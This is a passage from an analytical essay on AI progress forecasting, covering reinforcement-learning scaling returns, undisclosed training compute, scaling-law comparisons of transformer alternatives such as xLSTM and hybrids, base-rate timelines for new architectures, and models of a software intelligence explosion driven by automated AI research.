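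OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to work out the scale himself, and a single exam may not represent other tasks. Still, there is good reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem and get only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information.

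Ord also worries about cost, because a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If recent progress came mostly from longer reasoning, it would become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees. One of its readers suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If the two grow at the same rate, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays the same, and the longer reasoning is affordable.

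Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it used so little compute compared with pretraining. A company that spends 1% as much compute on it as on pretraining can multiply that amount by 100 while only doubling its total training compute. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. According to a comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the faster growth in METR's time horizons may come from this catching up, which was nearly complete for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. In that case, the gain happens once and brings the longer trend forward by less than a year. After that, if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and Ord's slope is right, each year's extra reinforcement learning would help about as much as letting the model reason for 1.9 times as long.

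Progress did not slow when the catching up should have ended, but this does not refute the argument, because pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall quickly at about that time. That fall could have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning.

That fall does count against another of Ord's claims, that the era of pretraining scaling was ending. But he accepts that loss may keep following the scaling laws. He treats as separate questions how fast developers will increase pretraining compute and how much each tenfold increase is worth in practice. GPT-4.5 gave him some support on the second question.

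### The speed-up of 2024

Reasoning models arrived at about the time overall progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. The fitted trend steepens by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-4o, in May 2024, scored only 2.6 points above the GPT-4 of 14 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, scored 33.7 points above GPT-4o. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration because GPT-4 had been a large jump when it appeared, so Epoch AI's fitted trend is a better guide.

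The cause is less clear than the timing. The estimated break comes about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that, within a few months of each other, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. This measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, the gains are largest on the kinds of task that developers train for.

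The agreement between Epoch AI and METR may also be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks are partly shaped by the models they measure, so the same flaw could have produced an apparent acceleration in both sets of results.

Improvements in loss and capability sped up at different times. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz infers that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. When loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, capability scores did not speed up to match, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis. The relation also varies between individual Claude models: loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while loss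 fell by 0.006 and the score rose by 2 points from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. So Gwern's 2020 argument that lower loss brings intelligence may hold over long periods, but loss has been a poor predictor of progress from one model to the next.

### The missing compute figures

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to algorithms. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their figures. Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few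 tens of millions of dollars.

A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 320 times what GPT-3 used, well below the 1,000-fold minimum in Finnveden's extrapolation. If the largest runs had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, they would have reached about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. Some of the best models of that year therefore used less than a seventh of that amount. This is the strongest evidence from any laboratory that scale alone did not produce recent progress.

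The compute used in a single training run can understate how much compute progress needs. Kaplan thinks Anthropic might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The figure for one run also leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that helped train the smaller one, as Claude 3.5 Opus reportedly did.

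The disclosures also don't show whether the better methods saved a constant share of compute or a growing one. A loss curve plotted against time would look the same whether a company used 100 times as much compute with an old method or the same compute with a method 100 times as efficient. OpenAI has not published the compute behind its curve, and Anthropic has given only an upper limit on compute for most of its recent models.

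Even the total gain is impossible to work out, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. With an exponent of 0.093, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 6 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss were zero, 110 times if it were 0.5, and 430,000 times if it were 0.7. All three are possible, since they are below 0.732, the loss OpenAI has reached.

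If laboratories' figures included the compute for each released model, readers who also knew the slope of the old method's curve could separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better methods. To show whether the slope has changed, a laboratory would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with its own old and new methods and publish the results. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies for data on how the savings from new methods vary with scale. He thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so they may already have much of the data.

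## Whether and when a better-scaling architecture will arrive

Researchers outside the leading laboratories have already published some of the measurements that Davidson asks for. They fitted scaling laws to possible replacements for the transformer and to heavily modified transformers, and compared them with an ordinary transformer. Most of the newer designs need less compute, but the reduction is usually by about the same factor at every scale.

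### Ten architectures in 2022

The first broad comparison favoured the transformer. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. They fitted a line to each architecture's results to measure how much it gained from added compute. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. The slope was 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, and 0.25 for the Performer, which approximates attention so that the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

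Some designs that scaled poorly looked good at small sizes. The smallest Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the smallest plain transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but the largest had a higher loss than the largest plain transformer (1.55 against 1.49). Tay and colleagues advised developers to be cautious about spending heavily on a model that changes attention drastically.

Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so these slopes measure how much each design gains from a larger network without more text. That makes them different from the scaling exponents discussed so far. Training compute for the plain transformers also varied only about 50-fold. The researchers say they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model badly, so that design's low slope (0.23) is weak evidence of how well it scales.

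### The return of recurrent networks

The strongest alternatives to the transformer since then have been recurrent networks. Like the LSTM, they keep a memory of fixed size, so producing each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But their rule for updating the memory is linear, unlike the LSTM's, so a chip can process a whole passage in parallel during training. State-space models such as Mamba, most forms of linear attention and the xLSTM all work this way.

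Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, helped run the largest of these tests. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with compute budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer built like Llama 2 across the whole range, but its scaling exponent was no better. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the xLSTM's compute saving shrinks by 14% with every tenfold increase in compute, but the difference is too small to rely on.

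The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute to process context. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against the number of parameters, the best xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line. An xLSTM does better for a given amount of compute mainly because the compute it saves on attention can go toward a larger network. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, and longer passages increased the advantage. The xLSTM also responds faster. Given a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size.

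*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used short programs to demonstrate a drawback of fixed-size memory. A recurrent network, which has such a memory, made mistakes when looking up bits from a long list that a program had stored, while a transformer could look up any of them. However, the recurrent network could work out the final values of variables that a program had updated many times, which the transformer could not do. A hybrid of the two did well on both tasks and on a third that combined them.

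Merrill and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to transformers and to hybrids with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, using budgets from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. They could not statistically distinguish the two designs' exponents. When they gave both designs the same exponents, 0.22 for parameters and 0.22 for data, the hybrid had a clearly lower coefficient for data (83.7 against 94.9). With these values, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid, or (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), to bring the data part of the loss to the same level at any scale. They explain the hybrid's advantage with the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues, arguing that a network that can carry out more kinds of computation can learn more of the skills that text requires.

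The saving also appeared in a far larger run of about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed 35% fewer tokens than the comparable Olmo 3 transformer to reach the same loss on web text. Merrill and colleagues project that the token saving will rise from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. That rise depends partly on small differences between fitted constants that their data do not determine precisely, so it is weak evidence that the advantage grows with model size.

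For companies, the lower running cost of linear attention may matter more than either constant in the scaling law. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid of linear and full attention. It outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also fitted scaling curves on which hybrids consistently performed better. For models that handle images and text, *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found similar power laws for linear and ordinary attention, so the only gain there was lower cost.

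Rival architectures have so far modified the transformer more than they have replaced it, and the largest open models now include hybrids. Kimi K3, from July 2026, combines mixture of experts, recurrent layers and a minority of attention layers. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

### Why small trials rarely settle the exponent

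*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) includes enough data to show how easily a researcher could misjudge an exponent. It compares a transformer with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, at compute budgets from about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table gives the losses after training on 6 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Transformer | KDA | KDA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
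| 47 million | 2.9463 | 2.9247 | 0.0216 |
| 124 million | 2.7188 | 2.6869 | 0.0319 |
| 302 million | 2.5789 | 2.5243 | 0.0546 |
| 588 million | 2.4892 | 2.4496 | 0.0396 |
| 983 million | 2.4282 | 2.3905 | 0.0377 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.3725 | 2.3359 | 0.0366 |

The lead more than doubles across the three smallest sizes, then shrinks at the larger ones. A researcher who had tested only the three smallest might have reported a better scaling exponent.

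Fitting a curve to all the runs does not remove the problem. Siems and colleagues used the formula

L = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k

which gives an exponent for compute of kαβ/(α + β). When they fitted each design separately, their constants imply an exponent of 0.092 for the transformer and 0.103 for KDA. KDA's saving would then grow by 27% with every tenfold increase in compute. But the separate fits also gave the two designs different irreducible losses, 1.09 and 1.21, and a curve with a higher floor has to fall more steeply towards it to pass through the same points. The irreducible loss ought to be the same for both. When the researchers fixed it at a single value from a larger study, both exponents came to about 0.084, which means a constant saving.

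Siems and colleagues held back the largest run of each design as a test. Both kinds of fit predicted its loss to within 0.005, so the test could not show which was right. Extending the two fits to the compute budgets of leading laboratories would give very different estimates of the savings from the same experiments.

KDA's lead also depends on which transformer it is compared with. In the largest run, KDA led one version by 0.058 but led another by only 0.033. The second version differed mainly in normalising the vectors that attention compares, so a single improvement to the transformer closed over 40% of the gap. The comparison may also be unfair to KDA, because Siems and colleagues reused learning rates and batch sizes that others had tuned for transformers. They compared Mamba at only one size, so their results cannot be used to estimate a scaling exponent for it.

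### Designs that seem to change the exponent

The best evidence that a change of architecture can still steepen the scaling curve for language models comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers trained a transformer with an opening group of layers, a core and a closing group, and added more core blocks partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so added depth may justify the extra compute only once they have moved on to harder ones. The researchers tuned each design separately for each training budget, and they think earlier studies may have missed the effect by not doing so.

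The growing transformer needed 1.55 times less compute than an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP. Chen and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of up to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much compute. Its loss matched the predicted curve, which puts the saving at that scale at 1.8 times. They project that the saving will grow to 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about 20 times less compute. Most of that gain must come from better data and other improvements since 2020, because the saving over their own ordinary transformer was only 1.8 times.

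If both curves approach the same irreducible loss, the projected growth corresponds to an exponent about 5% higher, compared with 33% for the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer. A 5% difference is hard to confirm because, at the losses Siems and colleagues measured in their largest runs, it would change the loss gap between two designs by only about 0.01 for each tenfold increase in compute. That is less than half the effect of normalising the attention vectors. Other groups need to repeat the result before forecasters rely on it.

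Mixture of experts may have a larger effect. Its advantage grows with the training budget in the scaling laws that Chen and colleagues cite and in the studies that Forethought cites.

*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a larger change outside language, with a training exponent 1.39 times as large when the network attends to only selected parts of a user's history. At that ratio, the compute saving grows about 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in the new system's compute. Attention over long histories takes a lot of compute, so the gain may come from processing context with less compute, as with the xLSTM, rather than from learning faster from each example.

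An advance as large as the transformer should be easier to notice than any of these. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was already about eightfold in Gundlach and colleagues' small networks, and no published recurrent or hybrid design has a comparable lead over the transformer. If a successor that much better than the transformer exists, it is either secret or has only a small lead at small scale.

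### Nine more years?

Forecasters cannot predict from tests of existing designs when someone will invent a new one, so some use base rates. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take early dates seriously. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally important advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expected 16 years, with a 25% chance within five.

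The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance. If that period has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). With T = 9, that gives 10% within one year, 25% within three, 36% within five and 50% within nine. The rule also gives a 10% chance that the transformer stays dominant for more than another 81 years.

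One test of the rule is the LSTM, which dates from 1997. A forecaster applying the rule in 2006 would have given a median of 2015 for its successor, and the transformer came in 2017. By 2016, the rule would have put the chance of a successor in the following year at 5%. A harder case is the gap in Alexander's list of landmarks between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. A forecaster in 1976 would have given a median of 1985 and been wrong by 25 years. Neither case refutes the rule, which implied a 21% chance of a wait as long as the second one. But the rule spreads probability so widely that few outcomes could count against it.

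Estimates of when the next advance will arrive depend heavily on which past advances count. After deep learning, Alexander lists the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so anyone who extended that pattern would expect the next advance almost immediately. But the last two entries are methods of training or using a model, and nobody has shown that either improved a pretraining exponent. If the list includes only new architectures with a large, measured improvement in the exponent for language, the transformer is the only entry, which is not enough to establish a rate.

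Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He replies that fields usually attract enough new researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI research has grown so fast that the next advance should come sooner than the rule predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and keeps growing at that rate. The next three years or so would then contain as much research as the previous nine, and applying the rule to effort instead of time would cut the median wait from nine years to about three.

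But the same growth also means that the transformer has remained dominant through far more research than the LSTM did. That is a reason to think its successor is harder to find, or that much of the remaining improvement will come from modifications like mixture of experts. Nine years is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but Alexander treats it as an upper bound, which the evidence does not support.

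He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once it exists, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers. This argument is persuasive once a laboratory has recognised that a method is better, but recognition may be slow if the method's advantage is small in inexpensive trials. Merrill and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether even hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching.

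Alexander thinks that laboratories will ignore new paradigms until language models stop improving, and that progress will then resume at the old rate. If so, extrapolating current scaling gives the right date for AGI even if transformers fall short. This is a good argument if the new paradigm only removes an obstacle. But a method with a better scaling exponent would be worth adopting before transformers stalled, and each further increase in compute would then bring more progress than before.

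### A better exponent or a missing ability?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes closest to predicting a better exponent. In March 2026 he said "I bet there is another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. He added that he would look for such a breakthrough with AI's help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission that scaling will not produce AGI. However, the words Marcus quotes do not rule out transformers reaching AGI at a higher price.

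Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling language models will not lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. He counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have lost faith in pure scaling. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Marcus expects the first AGIs to combine deep learning with something else, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they may use deep learning but not language models.

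"We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", LeCun said in 2025, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of the exact words or pixels, and he wants to pair it with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using an early version moved unfamiliar objects on command. Nobody has yet built such a system that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

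Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". His claim about where progress will come from is consistent with research producing either a better scaling exponent or a new ability.

*Transformer* finds two abilities missing: learning from experience after training, when a language model's parameters no longer change, and learning from only a little experience. Waymo's cars do learn from driving, but they have needed more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Kokotajlo and Patel named similar gaps.

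Surveys tend to mix these claims. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could have chosen that answer because transformers improve too slowly with compute, or because they lack something that no amount of compute would supply. The survey also came before language models' success at the Mathematical Olympiad.

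Altman's and LeCun's bets need different evidence. An architecture with a better exponent would reach a lower loss on the same budget, but its parameters could still stay fixed after training. A model that kept learning while in use might have the same exponent as current transformers. The scaling tests of hybrids, xLSTMs and growing transformers therefore count against the view that an advance on Altman's scale has already been published, but they provide very little evidence about whether LeCun or Marcus is right. Learning from less data is the one missing ability that such tests could detect, because it would lower the coefficient for data or raise its exponent.

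## Whether AI research could find better-scaling methods

Altman wants AI to help find the architecture he is betting on, and Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove the limits of current systems. Both views combine the two routes to AGI, because transformers would only have to scale until they were good enough at AI research to discover methods that scale better. A forecaster who expects transformers to fall short in most jobs could therefore still expect AGI soon. That forecast would depend on how good models become at research and whether better research can make up for a limited supply of computers.

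### A loop with a threshold

The usual model is the growth equation from Davidson's 2023 report, g = k·R^λ·S^(−β), where S is software efficiency, g is its growth rate and R is research effort. Suppose AI takes over all the research while the stock of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers, so R grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives

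g = c·S^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. The power λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though the number of automated researchers keeps growing. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r, and the threshold is 1. When r is 2, doubling the total research done so far quadruples efficiency. Forecasters call self-sustaining acceleration of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

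Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data.

Those two values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared efficiency gains with the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Tadepalli instead divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. On a log scale these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. The table also includes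 two earlier estimates that Tadepalli lists, one by Davidson and Houlden and one by Erdil and others.

| Source | Area | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
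| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would speed up or fade. The estimates also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Tadepalli's division would give 2.7 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, but 0.86 if it grew 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results imply. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

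The basic model also treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo the best researcher at OpenAI. Tadepalli therefore adds the condition that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. This is probably the easier condition to meet, judging by the growth in METR's time horizons. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The main objection concerns the compute needed for training and experiments, which the model leaves out.

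### The limit set by compute

Automated researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute. If compute accounts for the same share of progress and its supply stops growing, the effective value of r falls to a third of its original size, which puts all their estimates below 1.

How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on whether good researchers can make do with fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how four AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can easily replace the other. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured research compute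 in operations, so extra researchers could easily replace it. It was about zero when they measured compute as the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, too few to choose between these results. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which especially weakens the second result. Even a strong limit would leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) shows that with a moderate limit in the standard formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster.

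Efficiency gains that grow with scale strengthen the objection, because past estimates of r count some gains from larger training runs as the result of research. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A correction of that size would lower even the highest estimate of r in the table to about 1. Forethought says this could very plausibly block an explosion.

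A method with a better exponent would still help a laboratory that could not enlarge its training runs. In the earlier hypothetical example, with an exponent 25% higher, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gives the same result as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that hundredfold gain equals two and a half years of progress. But the laboratory would get this gain only once, and would need larger runs to increase it. To keep accelerating with fixed compute, automated researchers would have to keep making such discoveries.

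### What discoveries have cost so far

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3 three years later took about 8,000 times as much.

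The compute used to develop these innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute for the largest training runs. This suggests that experiments do not have to grow as fast as those runs. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published when they introduced an innovation, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Barnett also weighted every innovation equally, regardless of how much compute it saved.

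Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two changes, which took very different amounts of compute to demonstrate. The transformer was clearly better than the LSTM even in small networks, while the corrected split between model size and data barely helped in small runs. Chinchilla, the model that confirmed the correction, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, some 15,000 times the total for the transformer paper. Since no published successor to the transformer has a large lead in small trials, the methods left for automated researchers to find are more likely to be ones that need large training runs to confirm.

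Better extrapolation from small runs could reduce the compute that experiments need. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed improvement is not enough. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but that number then stops growing. For it to keep growing, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since scaling laws already allow predictions from very small models. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

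Researchers with fixed compute would also lose some of the help their predecessors had, because better-scaling methods become easier to recognise as training runs grow. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026's scale. But Forethought is also optimistic that today's much larger runs may have made useful methods available that nobody could have noticed before, in which case past rates of discovery are a poor guide.

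Post-training offers another way around the limit, because a laboratory can keep improving the same model without waiting for another pretraining run, which can take three months or more. Building better training tasks might also need less compute than testing new architectures. These methods could keep the loop going, and perhaps lead to AGI, without improving the pretraining exponent. Ho expects compute to be a strong limit and writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that he now considers an explosion less likely than he did. He still gives about a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

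### What AI contributes now

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to later Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

AI contributes most where people have set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

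The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest the next step. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

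In a longer experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is a serious weakness in a search for better-scaling methods because those methods have to work at large scale.

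Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's architectures and training methods can produce AI that can choose the right problems. If they can't, it thinks the way forward might be an architecture that replaces the transformer, which the automated researchers were supposed to find. Anthropic considers this unlikely and argues that most progress comes from incremental work that Claude already does well.

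Pachocki expects more from AI's own ideas. In OpenAI's post on loss, he predicts that an avalanche of pretraining advances could come "as soon as 2027", basing this on a comparison with the models' sudden success in mathematics. He adds that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years.

The comparison with mathematics is only partly reassuring, because testing a pretraining idea usually requires a training run and checking a proof doesn't. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments. The avalanche of insights he describes is plausible if many of the missed ones produce visible gains in small models. AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's latest models, but Pachocki has not said how, so outsiders cannot tell whether it supplied a new idea or a well-tuned version of an old one.

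### Learning a method that nobody has written about

Finding a successor to the transformer could make automated researchers worse at their jobs for a while. Models learn about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, and no comparable material would exist for its successor. Because models need many examples to learn something well, models that matched people at transformer research might fall behind them at research on a successor the models had invented. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could overcome it by generating many varied examples of the new method in use, or by finding ways to learn more from each example.

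Forethought also expects progress to slow once training data reach the level of the best human work. It argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because even if every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can still be shorter than the one before. This holds only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same from step to step. If each new method were harder to learn than the last, the effect would be like a larger β, and the loop could fade.

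Forethought is more confident that a learning method found inside a data centre would work outside it. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is poor at Go. If automated researchers found a method that learned as much from each example as people do, companies would no longer need huge collections of examples for every job. That would remove the weakness Patel considers most important.

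### An algorithm that needs little compute

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's, which would not depend on human text and would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training. He thinks language models might help people find such an algorithm, but only as ordinary research tools. If he is right, a shortage of compute would not hold back the discovery, and enlarging transformers would not be a step towards it.

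Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a very different learning algorithm can work. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he also argues from history. He sees small gains in language models since the transformer and takes them as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best any one approach can do. If so, a new approach might go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further work. He calls this weak evidence and says other fields might show a different pattern. Image recognition may be one, since Hernandez and Brown found a larger gain there.

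The brain's size is a problem for his hardware estimate. Storing one byte for each of its more than 100 trillion synapses would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. This objection would fail if most synapses store little that intelligence needs. The tests of xLSTMs and hybrids are also slight evidence against him, because quite different networks had nearly the same scaling exponent. But researchers trained all of them to predict text, so they are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns in another way.

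Continued failure to find a brain-like algorithm would be better evidence that no simple, cheap one exists. One of Byrnes's readers estimates that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs around $200,000, and that the price will fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many groups can afford to search at that price, so each year without success makes such an algorithm less likely. Byrnes has also made a prediction that could be proved wrong sooner, that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, whatever further training they get.
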